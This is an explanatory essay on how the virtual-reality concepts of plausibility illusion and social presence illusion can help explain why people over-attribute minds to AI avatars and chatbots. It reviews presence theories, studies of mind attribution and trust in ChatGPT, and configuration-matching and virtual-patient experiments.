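# Using the plausibility and social presence illusions to measure why people over-attribute minds to AI avatars

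## The two illusions and what it means to over-attribute a mind

People who talk to chatbots, voice assistants and on-screen characters often credit them with knowing, wanting or feeling things, which psychologists call mind attribution. Virtual reality researchers have long studied a similar response, in which people in a headset flinch or back away from things they know to be computer graphics. They explain it partly by distinguishing two illusions. The plausibility illusion is the sense that depicted events are really happening, and the social presence illusion is the sense of being with another mind. This distinction may help show which features of an AI avatar (the face, body or voice through which an AI system talks to a user) lead people to over-attribute a mind to it or rely on it too much.

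A man preparing for a job interview might practise with an AI avatar on his laptop. An animated face nods while he talks, and a synthetic voice asks why he left his last job. When he answers that the firm dismissed him, the face stops nodding. After a short pause, the voice says, "I'm sorry, that must have been hard." He notices that his palms are damp and that he has said thank you.

Suppose a man in a job interview with an AI avatar has damp palms and thanks the interviewer. His damp palms mostly reflect the plausibility illusion, the sense that an interview is really taking place, while his thanks mostly reflect the social presence illusion, the sense that somebody is conducting it. One illusion can be strong while the other is weak. He could be nervous even though the interviewer seems little more than a questionnaire read aloud. Or the interviewer could seem like somebody even while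 questions about a job he never applied for spoil the sense of an interview.

### Immersion, place, plausibility and social presence

Immersion is a property of equipment. Skarbez (2016), in *Plausibility Illusion in Virtual Environments*, defines it as the set of valid actions a system supports, where a valid action is anything the user can do that changes the virtual world or the user's view of it. By this definition, a headset that tracks the head is more immersive than a fixed desktop screen, because the headset could simulate the screen but not the other way around. Oh, Bailenson and Welch (2018), in *A Systematic Review of Social Presence*, likewise treat immersion as a measurable property of the machine, such as frame rate or field of view, and use "presence" for what the user feels. The man's laptop is low in immersion because leaning to the left does not change his view of the interviewer.

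Slater (2009), in *Place illusion and plausibility can lead to realistic behaviour in immersive virtual environments*, split the feeling of presence into two components. Place illusion is the sense of being in the depicted place, and plausibility illusion (Psi) is the sense that the depicted events are occurring. Skarbez gives the example of a virtual library. Seeing more bookshelves when you turn your head supports the place illusion, which breaks if the picture doesn't change. The plausibility illusion is supported when patrons keep quiet and breaks when they shout. The man at the laptop has almost no place illusion, since he sits in his kitchen and sees his kitchen. The concept of plausibility illusion therefore applies to chatbots only if it can arise without place illusion.

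Skarbez uses the term coherence for how far a scenario behaves as its user would expect, given what that user knows. For example, *A Separate Reality* (Slater et al., 2022) describes a virtual reconstruction of a 1983 rock concert in which the absence of smokers struck a participant as wrong. Only someone who knew that London theatres still allowed smoking at the time could have found fault with it.

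For the sense of somebody the vocabulary is less settled, and many authors have used "copresence" and "social presence" interchangeably. Skarbez and colleagues proposed fixed terms, which Shi (2019) reports in *Non-user Inclusive Design for Maintaining Harmony of Real-Virtual Human Interaction*. The copresence illusion is the feeling of being together in a space. The social presence illusion is the feeling of being with, and engaging with, a real sentient being. A virtual passenger asleep across the aisle can give copresence and little else, whereas an interviewer who reacts to bad news invites the social presence illusion. The same model of presence has a term for what the experience must provide, "company", meaning whether it offers the user others to be with. (Latoschik and Wienrich (2021), in *Congruence and Plausibility, not Presence?!*, put forward a rival model.)

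In virtual reality papers, an "avatar" is often a figure that a human controls and an "agent" one that a program controls, so by that usage an AI avatar is an agent. Slater and colleagues think the difference matters little for copresence, because control comes in degrees. For example, a person may supply the speech while an algorithm moves the face. They also doubt that copresence is a separate phenomenon, because in their view it follows whenever the place and plausibility illusions operate and extend to the characters. If the same is true of social presence, the sense that someone is there would be a special case of the sense that events are happening, and the two would be harder to tell apart in a chatbot.

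Slater's definitions of the place illusion and the plausibility illusion both require that the participant knows for sure that it is an illusion. Someone who comes to believe the depicted events are real therefore has a mistaken belief rather than an especially strong plausibility illusion.

Slater and colleagues illustrate the proviso with a virtual cube, apparently made of metal, that hangs in the air. A participant in a headset can walk around it and duck underneath. If it suddenly fell, they write, most people would jump backwards for fear of their toes, although only pixels on two small screens had changed colour. The jump is an as-if-real response, meaning a reaction that would fit a real event, whatever the person believes. The cube is an illustration, not a reported experiment, but clinical practice also suggests that people respond this way. Therapists have used virtual reality for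 about thirty years to expose anxious patients to what they fear, and Slater and colleagues point out that this can only work because patients feel the anxiety while knowing that the situation is virtual. The proviso is harder to apply to chatbots because their users may not know for sure what they are dealing with.

### Three things that go by the name of over-attribution

Over-attribution means crediting an AI system with more inner states than the evidence about that system supports. People use the word, and related terms such as "anthropomorphism", for three different situations, and the man with the interview could be in any of them.

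He could believe that a human recruiter is behind the animated face. This is a mistake about identity, and learning that no human is there would correct it. The same mistake is a current concern in health care. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising...* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier review of conversational AI in therapy, which raised the concern that users mistake the program for a human therapist.

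Or he could know that he is talking to software and still believe that the software feels sorry for him. The biologist Richard Dawkins gave a public example in spring 2026, after long conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Commentators disagreed about what he believed. Olson (2026), in *AI's Next Move Is Convincing Us Claude Has Feelings*, wrote that he came away believing Claude was conscious. Koplin and Moss (2026), in *Is Richard Dawkins right about Claude?*, wrote that he had expressed no certainty. In the longer extract in the Church Times, he says "I totally forget that they are machines", and adds that when he suspects Claude may not be conscious, "I do not tell her for fear of hurting her feelings". By that account, he stays tactful even when he doubts that Claude is conscious, which would normally be the reason for tact.

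*Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (Peters, 2026) makes the disagreement less surprising by distinguishing ten attitudes that the words "this chatbot is conscious" may express. At one end is strategic pretence, as when a company advertises a companion that "cares" but states on a help page that it is not sentient. Some people give the answer that seems expected in a survey, or repeat what their online community says. Others only imagine that the chatbot is conscious, much as they would with a cartoon character. Still others accept the claim as a working policy without judging it true, as a precaution, because wrongly denying consciousness may do more harm than wrongly granting it. Half-belief, full belief (biased or unbiased) and delusion come after these. A survey that asks whether ChatGPT is conscious can record all of these attitudes as the same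 answer.

Finally, the man could hold neither belief and still say thank you. The International Society for Presence Research, in *What is presence?*, describes people treating computers and avatars as living social entities "even though we know they're not". Peters gives the case of a user who sincerely denies that chatbots are conscious but feels guilty after insulting one, and suggests that the guilt may reveal an implicit attitude that conflicts with the stated one. It may not, since people also apologise to chairs they have bumped into, and a thank-you may be a habit triggered by the form of a conversation, without any attribution of a mind. The line between habit and attribution is blurred, though. *The Embodied Hijack* (2026) cites a systematic review in which users ascribed beliefs, intentions and goals to systems they acknowledged had none.

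A social response without a belief is most like the jump away from the cube. It is involuntary, as the jump is, so it differs from Peters's imaginative affirmation, in which a user can decide to play along with a character. Since the plausibility illusion includes the knowledge that nothing is really happening, it can directly explain only responses of this kind. An illusion could explain the two beliefs only if it led to them, with the avatar first seeming to be somebody and the user later concluding that it is. Whether this happens, and how often, is an empirical question.

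Over-trust is a separate failing, which means relying on a system more than its reliability warrants. If the avatar gives the man bad advice to name a salary first, he may follow it even though he regards the program as a mindless calculator, or even because he does.

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, tested how mind attribution relates to reliance. They asked 410 American adults to rate how capable ChatGPT was of consciousness and of twenty other mental states. The same people judged forty times which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, and could change each answer after seeing what they believed was ChatGPT's choice. The choices actually came from earlier human participants and were right about 62% of the time, no more often than the current participants' own first answers. When the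 advice contradicted them, participants switched in 58% of cases.

Participants who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT took more of its advice. Those who attributed more consciousness to it did not, with a correlation of −0.10 and strong Bayesian evidence against a positive link. Yet participants who rated its consciousness higher also reported trusting it more in general, with a correlation of 0.25, so their stated trust did not match their use of its advice. The study measured attributions and did not manipulate them, so it cannot show that believing the system is intelligent causes people to rely on it. The advice was also about the populations of countries, where a capacity to feel would not help an adviser, and advice about a quarrel with a spouse might give a different result. Still, the finding is enough to rule out using advice-taking as a stand-in for belief in an AI's feelings,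 or the reverse.

### Judging attributions while AI consciousness is in dispute

Calling an attribution of mind excessive seems to require knowing how much mind is there, and sometimes researchers do know. In a pilot study of the virtual concert, some women feared harassment, reporting that men in the audience ogled them and looked away when the women looked back. About half of the twenty participants perceived events of this sort. Slater and colleagues knew they had programmed no such behavior; at most, a virtual spectator's gaze briefly met a participant's by chance. The researchers could therefore say that the participants had supplied the intention themselves.

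Reading the code of a large language model, the kind of program behind current chatbots, cannot settle whether it is conscious. Most experts see little or no evidence that such systems are conscious, and some regard the evidence as inconclusive. *AI models as consciousness attributors* (2026) separates the question of whether a system is conscious from the question of what people base their judgement on when they say it is. The cues that sway people may not match what a given theory says would produce experience, so researchers can study the basis of the judgement without first settling whether the system is conscious.

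Researchers can even find errors in how people attribute minds to AI. Suppose half of the participants read a fixed set of replies from one model as plain text, and the other half hear the same replies from an animated face called Anna. The readers rate the system's capacity to feel at 10 out of 100, and the listeners rate it at 30 (the numbers are invented). The model's true capacity is the same in both conditions, so at least one rating must be wrong. Only the presentation differed, so the presentation caused the gap. This same-model criterion requires no theory of consciousness.

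The criterion doesn't establish which group is wrong. A sceptic will think both ratings are too high, while someone who believes the model has feelings may think the plain text made people underrate them. But a face and a name added from outside are no evidence about the model's feelings, so the extra twenty points have no support. The criterion also doesn't show that anyone was irrational. A participant who doesn't know that both versions use the same model might reasonably take an elaborate face as a sign of a more capable system.

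A test for over-attribution works best when the change stays outside the model. Koplin and Moss describe a chatbot's persona as a costume over a language model that "remains unchanged", and remark that the designers could just as well have asked for a squirrel. This goes a little too far, because developers commonly train the persona into the model, and even a bare instruction to act like a squirrel alters what the model computes. A defender of AI minds could therefore reply that the squirrel and the assistant differ internally. That reply doesn't apply when the same text is read in a new voice or the same product is given a new description. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) reports an effect of changing the description.

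Anyone who builds or regulates such systems first needs to find out which cues act through which illusion. A cue is any feature of the interface or wording that a user can perceive. Ferrario and colleagues list first-person pronouns, phrases such as "I understand", emojis, names and voices. The short pause before the avatar's condolence is also a cue. It might make the interview seem to be actually happening, make the interviewer seem to be somebody, or both, and the only way to tell is to vary the pause.

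The answer could also change what a designer or regulator should alter. Koplin and Moss consider a notice that the system is not conscious, an instruction to the chatbot to deny any inner life, and a redesign that drops the word "I" and the look of a messaging app. They suspect that the notice would do little and that the redesign might do most. A notice works by changing what people believe. If the man says thank you because of an illusion that persists despite what he knows, a notice will not stop him, and it would be better to change the voice or the pronoun. If he follows bad advice because the interview seems to be really happening, it might help more to interrupt the scenario now and then with a reminder that it is a rehearsal. If every cue affects both illusions together, distinguishing them will be of little use to designers or regulators, even if the distinction works well in virtual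 reality.

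## Theory: what should produce each illusion in a headset and in a chat

Whether a cue can change one illusion without changing the other depends on what produces each, and theorists disagree about that. Most of them had headsets or robots in mind, so their claims need some adapting before they apply to a man practising for an interview on his laptop.

### Slater's three conditions, moved to a chat

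According to *A Separate Reality*, the plausibility illusion depends on three conditions. The environment responds to what participants do, as when a virtual character looks back at someone who looks at it. Events refer to participants personally, as when a character smiles at them unprompted. And if the scene simulates something that could happen in reality, it matches what people familiar with such situations expect.

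The plausibility illusion can occur on an ordinary screen. Slater and colleagues hold that someone can interact with a virtual character on a normal monitor, with no sense of being in its space, and still fully accept that the interaction is happening. They compare this to a video call, though the comparison is a little loose because a video call involves a real person talking. In a chat with an AI system, messages really do pass back and forth, so the illusion has to concern what the exchange depicts, such as a job interview or a friend listening. The concept has little application to a chatbot that converts cups to grams, because that exchange depicts hardly anything.

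Chatbots reply to every message, so they are responsive almost by default, and this may leave designers little room to raise plausibility by making them more responsive. Replies can still vary in how closely they depend on the message. If the man says that his last firm dismissed him and the avatar answers "Great, thank you!", its reply does not depend on what he said. Such lapses are damaging in a headset. Slater and colleagues write that participants lose interest and move on once they realise that a virtual human is unaware of them.

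Personal reference is less automatic. The obvious chat features are the user's name and facts from earlier conversations, but these only partly match the unprompted smile because they usually appear in reply to the user. A closer equivalent is an unprompted message, such as "How did Tuesday go?" from a companion app on Wednesday morning.

Expectations are the hardest to satisfy, because they vary with what each person knows. Doctors who saw virtual patients complained that they couldn't read the computer screen on their virtual desk, which they would be able to do in a real consultation. In a virtual bar where researchers staged a violent argument about football, some participants objected that football fans would never drink in a place with that decor. Yet people being treated for fear of heights saw a whale swim between tall buildings and accepted it without comment. Players of a virtual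 chess game did not find it odd that the pieces flew to their squares, and one explained that this was how things were in that world.

In a chat, the avatar's behaviour has to fit its role, which depends on how the product presents itself. An instant answer to a long message is odd from a human recruiter but normal from software. A remark about a busy morning suits the recruiter but seems out of place if the avatar has introduced itself as an AI. Slater and colleagues make a similar point about looks, that people expect human behaviour from a realistic human figure and perhaps something else from a cartoon. So adding a human-like cue to a chatbot interviewer clearly labelled as AI might make it seem more like somebody while making the scene less coherent.

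Headset researchers can vary how objects respond, such as whether a door opens when pushed or a cube falls, without changing any character. In a text chat, everything that responds, refers to the user or meets an expectation comes from the interlocutor, so a change meant to make events more plausible also changes the character. An on-screen avatar gives experimenters slightly more to vary. They could keep the interviewer the same while changing the office behind it or the job advertisement displayed next to it.

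### The model of Skarbez, Brooks and Whitton

*A Survey of Presence and Related Concepts* (Skarbez, Brooks and Whitton, 2018) reviews existing models of presence and proposes one that builds on Slater's place and plausibility illusions. The model starts with three things the system and scenario provide: immersion, coherence and company. Immersion contributes to the place illusion, and coherence contributes to the plausibility illusion. Company, which means having somebody in the scene, contributes to copresence, the user's feeling of being together with them. Plausibility and copresence both contribute to the social presence illusion, because to feel engaged with a sentient being, users need someone to be there and need that someone's actions to seem to be really happening. The user's individual characteristics also matter.

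On the man's laptop, the avatar's face and voice supply company, and sensible interview questions supply coherence.

Because plausibility feeds social presence, the two illusions are not independent in this model. Let ΔP, ΔC and ΔS stand for the changes that a cue causes in plausibility, copresence and social presence. If the effects simply add up, then

ΔS = a·ΔP + b·ΔC

where a is the strength of the path from plausibility to social presence and b the strength of the path from copresence. Suppose that the short pause before the avatar's condolence raises plausibility by 10 points and copresence by 2, and that a is 0.6 and b is 0.5 (the numbers are invented). Social presence then rises by 7 points, and 6 of them come through plausibility. A researcher who only compared the scores would see plausibility go up by 10 and social presence by 7, and might conclude that the pause acts on both illusions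 in their own right. Yet nearly all of its effect on the sense of somebody would come from making the interview seem real.

Separating the illusions therefore means estimating the path from plausibility to social presence, and correlations between questionnaire scores won't give a trustworthy estimate. People who become absorbed easily will tend to score high on both illusions whatever the cue, which can make the path look strong. It would be better to change plausibility through something other than the character, such as a job advertisement that doesn't match the questions, and measure how much social presence changes. The model has no direct arrow from a cue to social presence, so an effect that remained after accounting for both paths would count against it.

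Copresence is hard to apply to text chat, because a text window offers no shared space. One could define the term more loosely, as having someone at the other end of the conversation. Otherwise b drops out of the equation, and a cue can raise social presence only by raising plausibility.

### Is there a second illusion, or even a first?

Slater and colleagues doubt that copresence is a separate phenomenon because it has the same requirements as the place and plausibility illusions. To feel that they share a space with a character, users must be able to walk around it, look behind it and hear its voice from the right direction, all of which the place illusion already requires. To take the interaction as real, they need characters that meet the conditions for plausibility by responding, sometimes making the first move and behaving as a human should.

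The argument works better for copresence than for social presence. A good chess program responds to every move, sometimes attacks unprompted and plays as an expert would expect, yet many players still feel they are playing a machine. Slater and colleagues could answer that the program doesn't behave as a human should. But then social presence would depend mostly on the expectation of a human, which is worth measuring separately.

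In *Congruence and Plausibility, not Presence?!*, Latoschik and Wienrich treat plausibility as a condition rather than an illusion. They argue that an illusion is a perception with nothing objective corresponding to it, whereas a headset supplies real images and sounds. They also argue that a feeling can't be false, although its cause may be artificial. In their model, plausibility arises when incoming information matches what the user's senses, perception and knowledge lead them to expect. Each of these three layers has a weight, so a gripping story can make up for crude graphics. Plausibility then gives rise to the feelings that researchers care about, including the feeling of being there and social presence.

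On this view, every cue affects social presence through plausibility, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two the avatar's pause works through, only which layer it works on. For example, a voice that lags behind the lips is a mismatch in perception, while a self-declared AI that mentions its busy morning contradicts what the user knows.

Their vocabulary has one clear advantage for research on chatbots. It describes social presence as a feeling that certain cues produce, which leaves open whether anybody is there. Calling social presence an illusion assumes that nobody is, which a few people dispute in the case of AI.

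Brubach and colleagues tested the model with virtual cubes in two experiments, which Slater and colleagues describe. In one, 40 people interacted with cubes that obeyed gravity and with cubes that floated. Some had heard beforehand that they would be weightless, and the others had heard nothing about it. If plausibility depends on a match with expectations, people who expected weightlessness should have found floating more plausible. But floating lowered the plausibility ratings in both groups, and 39 of the 40 people picked the normal cubes as more plausible. The second experiment, with 71 people and a much richer story, produced similar plausibility ratings.

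Brubach and colleagues took this as support for the model, since the objects' behaviour had broken plausibility. The story made no difference, which fits the model less well, but the weights can account for this because knowledge may have counted for little in this task. Slater and colleagues object to this flexibility and ask how anyone could test or reject such a weighted function. They were replying to an earlier version, *Coherence and Plausibility, not Presence* (2021), but the published article keeps the weights.

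Slater and colleagues mainly object to the questionnaire used to measure plausibility. It included statements such as "I am used to objects behaving this way", and a person who isn't used to floating cubes will disagree with that however vividly the cubes seem to float. They use "plausibility" to mean something closer to the exclamation "This is really happening!" than to a judgement about realism. No fantasy could be plausible by the questionnaire's standard, yet virtual experiences of flying like a superhero or leaving one's body have changed people's attitudes and behaviour.

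This objection seems right, and it also applies to chatbots. A user could agree that "the system behaved as I expected" about a spreadsheet. But exclamations are hard to observe in a chat, where no falling object provokes them. A researcher who gives up ratings of expectation needs another sign that the interview seems to be happening, and sweaty palms are useful only when the depicted event is stressful.

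### Three accounts from outside the dispute

Social psychologists and robotics researchers have explained similar reactions without using either illusion. In 2002 the psychologist Jim Blascovich and colleagues proposed a threshold model of social influence, in which people respond to a virtual figure as they would to a person once their belief that a human controls it and the realism of its behaviour together pass a threshold. More of one can make up for less of the other. A crude cartoon may be enough to make the man polite if he thinks that a recruiter is behind the face, but the behaviour must be far more lifelike if he knows that it is software. *Social Presence*, a set of lecture slides by Hartmann (2024), lists the model under the question of whether the other is a real person.

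Blascovich and Beall (2010) use four factors in *Digital Immersive Virtual Environments and Instructional Computing*. "Theory of mind" is the mind the user attributes to the figure, and "communicative realism" is how convincingly the figure communicates through movement, appearance and speech. "Behavioral systems level" distinguishes automatic reactions, such as a startle, from deliberate ones, such as deciding what to disclose. Automatic reactions are easier to trigger. "Self-relevance" is how much the encounter matters to the user.

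A chatbot user who knows that no human is typing but suspects that the system has a mind would score low on the older factor, believed human control, and high on the newer one, attributed mind. The change of factor also makes mind attribution a cause of social responses, whereas research on over-attribution treats it as a result. Both may be true, since a lifelike reply can suggest a mind, and suspecting a mind can make the next reply more affecting.

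The threshold is hard to locate in advance. Sutskova (2023) reports that virtual humans driven by either an AI or a person could affect participants' cognition. This is compatible with the model if the AI-driven figures behaved realistically enough, but the result can't test the model without an independent measure of how much realism is enough.

The "computers are social actors" account does not rely on beliefs about who or what is there. *Computers Are Social Actors* (Nass, 1992) described experiments in which people who knew computers well still judged them by social rules, such as the rule that praise from others is more valid than self-praise. Nass and colleagues later used the same reasoning to predict that people would treat a computer as a teammate. *The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass) extended the claim to television and other media, and suggested that the human brain has not evolved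 fast enough to keep up with these media.

Nass and Moon call such responses mindless, meaning that a cue triggers a well-practised social habit before the user considers whether it applies. Their examples include politeness and reciprocity towards computers. In another example, people thought a television set labelled as a specialist provided better content than one labelled as a generalist, although hardly anyone would think a television has a mind.

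Nass and Moon reject anthropomorphism as an explanation, although Nass had described the participants as exhibiting it in a 1992 abstract. The explanation matters because a researcher can count thank-yous as evidence of mind attribution only if they are not mere habit.

Clark and Fischer doubt in *Social robots as depictions of social agents* (2022) that the responses are automatic, because people differ so much. In a laboratory study, 97% of children and teenagers returned a robot's greeting, compared with 78% of people in the lobby of a Danish concert hall and only 40% in a laboratory study with a talking wheelchair. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they give no comparable figures for human greeters. People in lobbies also ignore human strangers, and an automatic habit can still depend on the setting.

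Clark and Fischer propose instead that people take a social robot as a depiction, as they do a puppet or a character in a play. Michelangelo's *David* is a block of Carrara marble, a statue in the shape of a man, and the biblical David about to fight Goliath, and visitors can talk about any of the three. The interview avatar is also three things: software on a laptop, a face and voice that portray an interviewer, and the interviewer they portray. Users engage with the character while knowing that it is a portrayal, and they can switch very quickly between treating it as the character and as a robot or software. One Danish woman lifted her glass to a robot that had said "Cheers!", then talked about it to her friend in Danish, which would have been rude in front of a person.

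On this account, people can feel emotion without believing anything false. About a fifth of 150 students who watched a funeral clip from the film *Steel Magnolias* cried, and presumably none of them thought that anyone had died. Their sadness was real, and it was about a character. Similarly, the man would be thanking the interviewer rather than the software.

The account also helps explain muddled answers about minds. Among 90 children and teenagers who had spent 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie, 60% said that it had feelings and 89% said that a person could sell it. Clark and Fischer point out that "Robovie" can name the machine or the character, so the same child could sensibly say yes to both. In *On depicting social agents*, Clark and Fischer (2023) add that many ratings of minds are metaphors. They suggest that people would have said no if researchers had asked whether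 a pillow that gives hugs "really or actually or literally" has a mind of its own. They did not test this, and it may not hold for chatbots. Some users sincerely believe that a chatbot is conscious, which pretence cannot explain.

Carroll (2023), in *When Pinocchio becomes a real boy*, objects that robots built on interactive technology conflate the character with the prop. The objection has some force for AI avatars, because the software that portrays the interviewer also determines what the interviewer says, whereas a ventriloquist's dummy has a separate ventriloquist. Some of what a character does is also real. Clark and Fischer accept that a robot character can kick a real ball, and an interviewer character can likewise give advice that the man follows on the day.

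The depiction account and Slater's lead to different predictions about what happens after a breakdown. Slater and colleagues expect the place illusion to return after a glitch, because the head tracking that produced it is still running, but they expect plausibility to stay lost once it fails. They admit there is little evidence for this so far. Clark and Fischer agree that an inconsistency disrupts the experience and draws attention to the artefact, but they think people may switch between seeing the character and seeing the artefact. An experimenter could freeze the avatar for five seconds, let it carry on, and check whether the man's reactions recovered.

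Clark and Fischer also stress that people build up shared knowledge with a particular individual, not with a type of being. Memory should therefore matter a good deal in a chatbot, and it is a useful cue for comparing all six accounts. Suppose the man knows the avatar is an AI, and it opens their second session by asking how Tuesday's interview went. None of these researchers considered this case, so the predictions below are inferences.

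| Account | Predicted effect of the question | What would count against the account |
|---|---|---|
| Slater and colleagues | Plausibility rises because the event refers to the user, and the sense of being with someone rises with it | The sense of being with someone rises and plausibility does not |
| Skarbez and colleagues | Social presence rises as far as the gains in plausibility and copresence would carry it | Social presence rises further than the two paths can explain |
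| Latoschik and Wienrich | Plausibility rises if the user expects the system to remember and falls if not, and social presence follows | An unexpected memory lowers plausibility but raises social presence |
| Blascovich and Beall | Little changes unless the added realism takes the user over the threshold, which happens sooner for automatic reactions | Social responses grow steadily with each small gain in realism |
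| Nass and Moon | The user becomes more polite and forthcoming, with no change in mind attribution | Only users who attribute more mind become more polite |
| Clark and Fischer | Users who play along treat the character as someone they have a history with, and their beliefs about the software stay the same | Users credit the software itself with more of a mind, even when the question says "literally" |

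## Virtual reality experiments: matching, interruptions and bodily responses

Testing these predictions requires measuring how real an event seems to someone, or how much a character seems like somebody, and neither feeling can be observed directly. Virtual reality researchers mostly use questionnaires, which have weaknesses. They have also asked participants to rebuild a feeling by adjusting the equipment, recorded the moments when an illusion fails, and measured heart rate, sweating and behaviour. Most of this work concerns the place and plausibility illusions, so its implications for social presence usually have to be inferred.

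### Matching a feeling instead of rating it

In *Presence at SIGGRAPH 2010*, Slater (2010) compares presence to colour. A physicist can measure how much energy a light carries at each wavelength, but this doesn't settle what colour a person will see, and two lights with quite different spectra can look identical. Colour scientists therefore use matching. An observer looks at a patch of the target colour and adjusts red, green and blue projectors, which shine on a second patch, until the two patches look the same. The observer doesn't have to rate the target's redness on a scale from 1 to 7. With enough matches from enough people, scientists can predict which lights will look alike to an average observer. Slater proposes treating a virtual reality system as the light and the illusion as the colour.

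Slater, Spanlang and Corominas (2010) tried this in *Simulating virtual environments within virtual environments as the basis for a psychophysics of presence*. Because a good headset can simulate worse equipment, participants could compare many systems without taking it off. The experimenters varied four factors, which gave 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 possible configurations. The lighting was simple shading, realistic but fixed, or realistic with shadows and reflections that changed in real time. The field of view was small or large. The display was either the headset itself or a simulated projection wall. Participants had no virtual body, a motionless one, or one that copied their movements.

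In this configuration matching experiment, all 20 participants first saw the scene with every factor at its highest level. The experimenters asked ten of them to attend to their sense of being there, and the other ten to their sense that the situation was really occurring. After training with the four factors, participants returned to the scene with the settings turned down. At certain points they could raise one factor, within a limited budget, and they stopped when they thought the original feeling had returned. Each participant completed five trials.

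Participants matching the place illusion tended to choose the wide field of view and the headset first, and then a virtual body that moved with them. Those matching plausibility put much more effort into the lighting, although a virtual body mattered to them too. According to *A Separate Reality*, the two groups also stopped at different final configurations.

Both groups had the same scene and the same options, so the instruction must have made the difference, apart from chance differences between two groups of ten. This is good evidence that people can attend to the two illusions separately. It is less clear that the second group was attending to plausibility in Slater's sense. People told to look for the feeling that something is really occurring might just choose better lighting because it looks more realistic. *A Separate Reality* presents it as an advantage of the method that only the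 matches count, whatever participants take the feeling to be, but the experimenters still had to use words to tell people which feeling to match.

Participants also had to match the target from memory, whereas in colour matching it stays in view. They knew what the best configuration contained, so they could have restored its features one by one without consulting any feeling.

The lighting result could still reflect plausibility itself. The best lighting changed as participants moved, which made the environment more responsive to them. Slater, Lotto and colleagues (2009), in *How we experience immersive virtual environments*, report that real-time shadows and reflections, including those of the participant's own virtual body, increased both reported presence and appropriate bodily responses. Yet Skarbez cites work in which a virtual pit with good lighting and one drawn as a bare black-and-white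 grid caused about the same stress. The two results are compatible if the lighting has to respond to the person but need not look especially realistic. The 2010 experiment can't settle this, because its best lighting was both the most realistic and the most responsive.

Later researchers removed the instruction. In a 2020 study by Murcia-López and colleagues, participants adjusted an avatar giving a TED-style talk however they preferred, for any reason. Llobera and colleagues then had a learning program propose changes and learn which ones each participant accepted. Küçüktütüncü, Macia-Varela and colleagues used a similar program with 26 participants in *The Role of Sensorimotor Contingencies and Eye Scanpath Entropy in Presence*. Asking for preferences avoids suggesting the researchers' concepts to participants, but it also means the researchers can't tell which illusion a change affected.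 For example, the man practising for his interview might prefer a friendlier interviewer who makes the interview less believable.

### What makes a virtual bar seem real

Skarbez used configuration matching to ask which aspects of coherence matter most for plausibility. Skarbez, Neyret and colleagues (2017) also reported the experiment in *A Psychophysical Experiment Regarding Components of the Plausibility Illusion*. Twenty-one participants sat in a virtual bar with a football at their feet and a mirror in front of them, near a bartender and two young men who were chatting. Four factors had three levels each, giving 81 configurations.

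| Factor | Lowest level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other people | Idle movements only, and nobody leaves | Realistic talking and walking; one man walks past the participant | The man stops, looks at the participant and comments on their football |
| Own body | Only the feet are visible | Legs move, arms and torso are frozen | The whole body copies the participant's movements |
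| Football | Stops as soon as the foot leaves it | Behaves normally about half the time | Behaves normally |
| Setting | Simple geometric shapes | An upscale restaurant | A bar |

Participants first experienced the best version, and the experimenter told them to remember their "optimal sensation of reality". In each of eight trials, they then started from a poor configuration and asked for one improvement at a time until they felt that sensation again.

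Skarbez analysed the order of the improvements as a Markov chain. This is a description of something that moves between states, in which the chance of each next move depends only on the present state. In snakes and ladders, for example, a player's chances depend on the square they are on and not on how they got there. Here the 81 configurations are the squares and each improvement is a move. Skarbez counted 936 moves and used them to fill in a table, P, that gives the probability of going from any configuration to any other in a single move. If s is the starting configuration, then

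pₙ = s·Pⁿ

gives the probability of being in each configuration after n improvements.

A rough calculation shows how this works. When participants could see only their feet, they chose to improve the body 84% of the time. From the counts Skarbez gives, they chose it about 79% of the time when the body was half finished. Multiplying the two suggests that around two-thirds of people who started with only feet would have a fully moving body after two improvements. (The real analysis uses separate probabilities for each configuration.)

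Participants clearly prioritised the body, which was at its highest level in 99.4% of the configurations they accepted as matching. Once the body was complete, they chose to improve the setting next a little over half the time. They generally improved the ball and the other people last. They rarely accepted virtual people who only idled (3 of 165 matches), but they often accepted a match without the man who stopped to talk to them.

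That last result is a little surprising. On Slater's account, an event that refers to the participant personally should add a good deal to plausibility, and the man's remark about their football was such an event. Perhaps the remark mattered less than the body because it lasted only a few seconds, while the body was there all the time. The experimenters had also drawn attention to the body by seating participants in front of a mirror and asking them to move their arms and legs. The ranking may also depend on how good or bad the levels of each factor happened to be, since there is no reason to think that a step from one level to the next is equally large for each factor.

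The analysis also treats the eight trials as independent, which Skarbez acknowledges is a simplification. Men accepted only the best ball behaviour in 64% of their matches and women in 39%. The difference looks clear (p = 0.0018), but the 165 matches came from only ten men and eleven women, so the true uncertainty is larger. If some people care about the ball throughout and others ignore it, the next move also depends on who is choosing, and the Markov chain averages over the two groups.

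All participants tried to match the same sensation, so the study can help to rank the contributors to plausibility but can't show whether any of them would rank differently for social presence. It would have been easy to ask half of the participants to match their sense of being with the men in the bar instead.

### A virtual patient who makes mistakes

An earlier experiment by Skarbez is closer to talking with an AI avatar on a laptop, because the participants had a conversation and wore no headset. Thirty-two medical students each spent about ten minutes interviewing a virtual patient with stomach pain. The patient appeared on a large 3D television or as an animated face projected into a plastic head. An experimenter chose the patient's answers from a set of recordings, but the students thought speech recognition was producing them.

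For half of the students, the experimenter answered as quickly and accurately as possible. For the others, the experimenter followed a script that required mistakes at fixed points, such as ignoring the student on the fourth exchange and giving the same answer twice in a row on the ninth. Skarbez had planned to use real speech recognition to produce the mistakes, but this failed because the software recognized some students' speech almost perfectly and others' hardly at all.

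The mistakes made no detectable difference to how well students did the interview or to their scores on a standard questionnaire for rating simulated patients. Two other measures differed slightly, with a 79% probability that students in the group with mistakes moved their heads more and a 77% probability that they gave lower answers to the question "How strongly did you sense that the patient was watching you?" According to the dissertation's summary, these students also looked at the patient less. The equipment tracked their heads, not their eyes, so this claim is based partly on what the experimenters noticed.

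These results are weak. With priors as vague as Skarbez's, a probability of 79% is roughly equivalent to a one-sided p-value of 0.2 in a conventional test, and these were two of many measures. Still, the question about being watched is interesting because it was the only one directly about how the patient behaved towards the student. The script changed the patient's replies but not the patient's gaze. If the effect is real, students judged whether the patient was attending to them partly by whether the answers made sense, which is also the main evidence available to someone typing to a chatbot.

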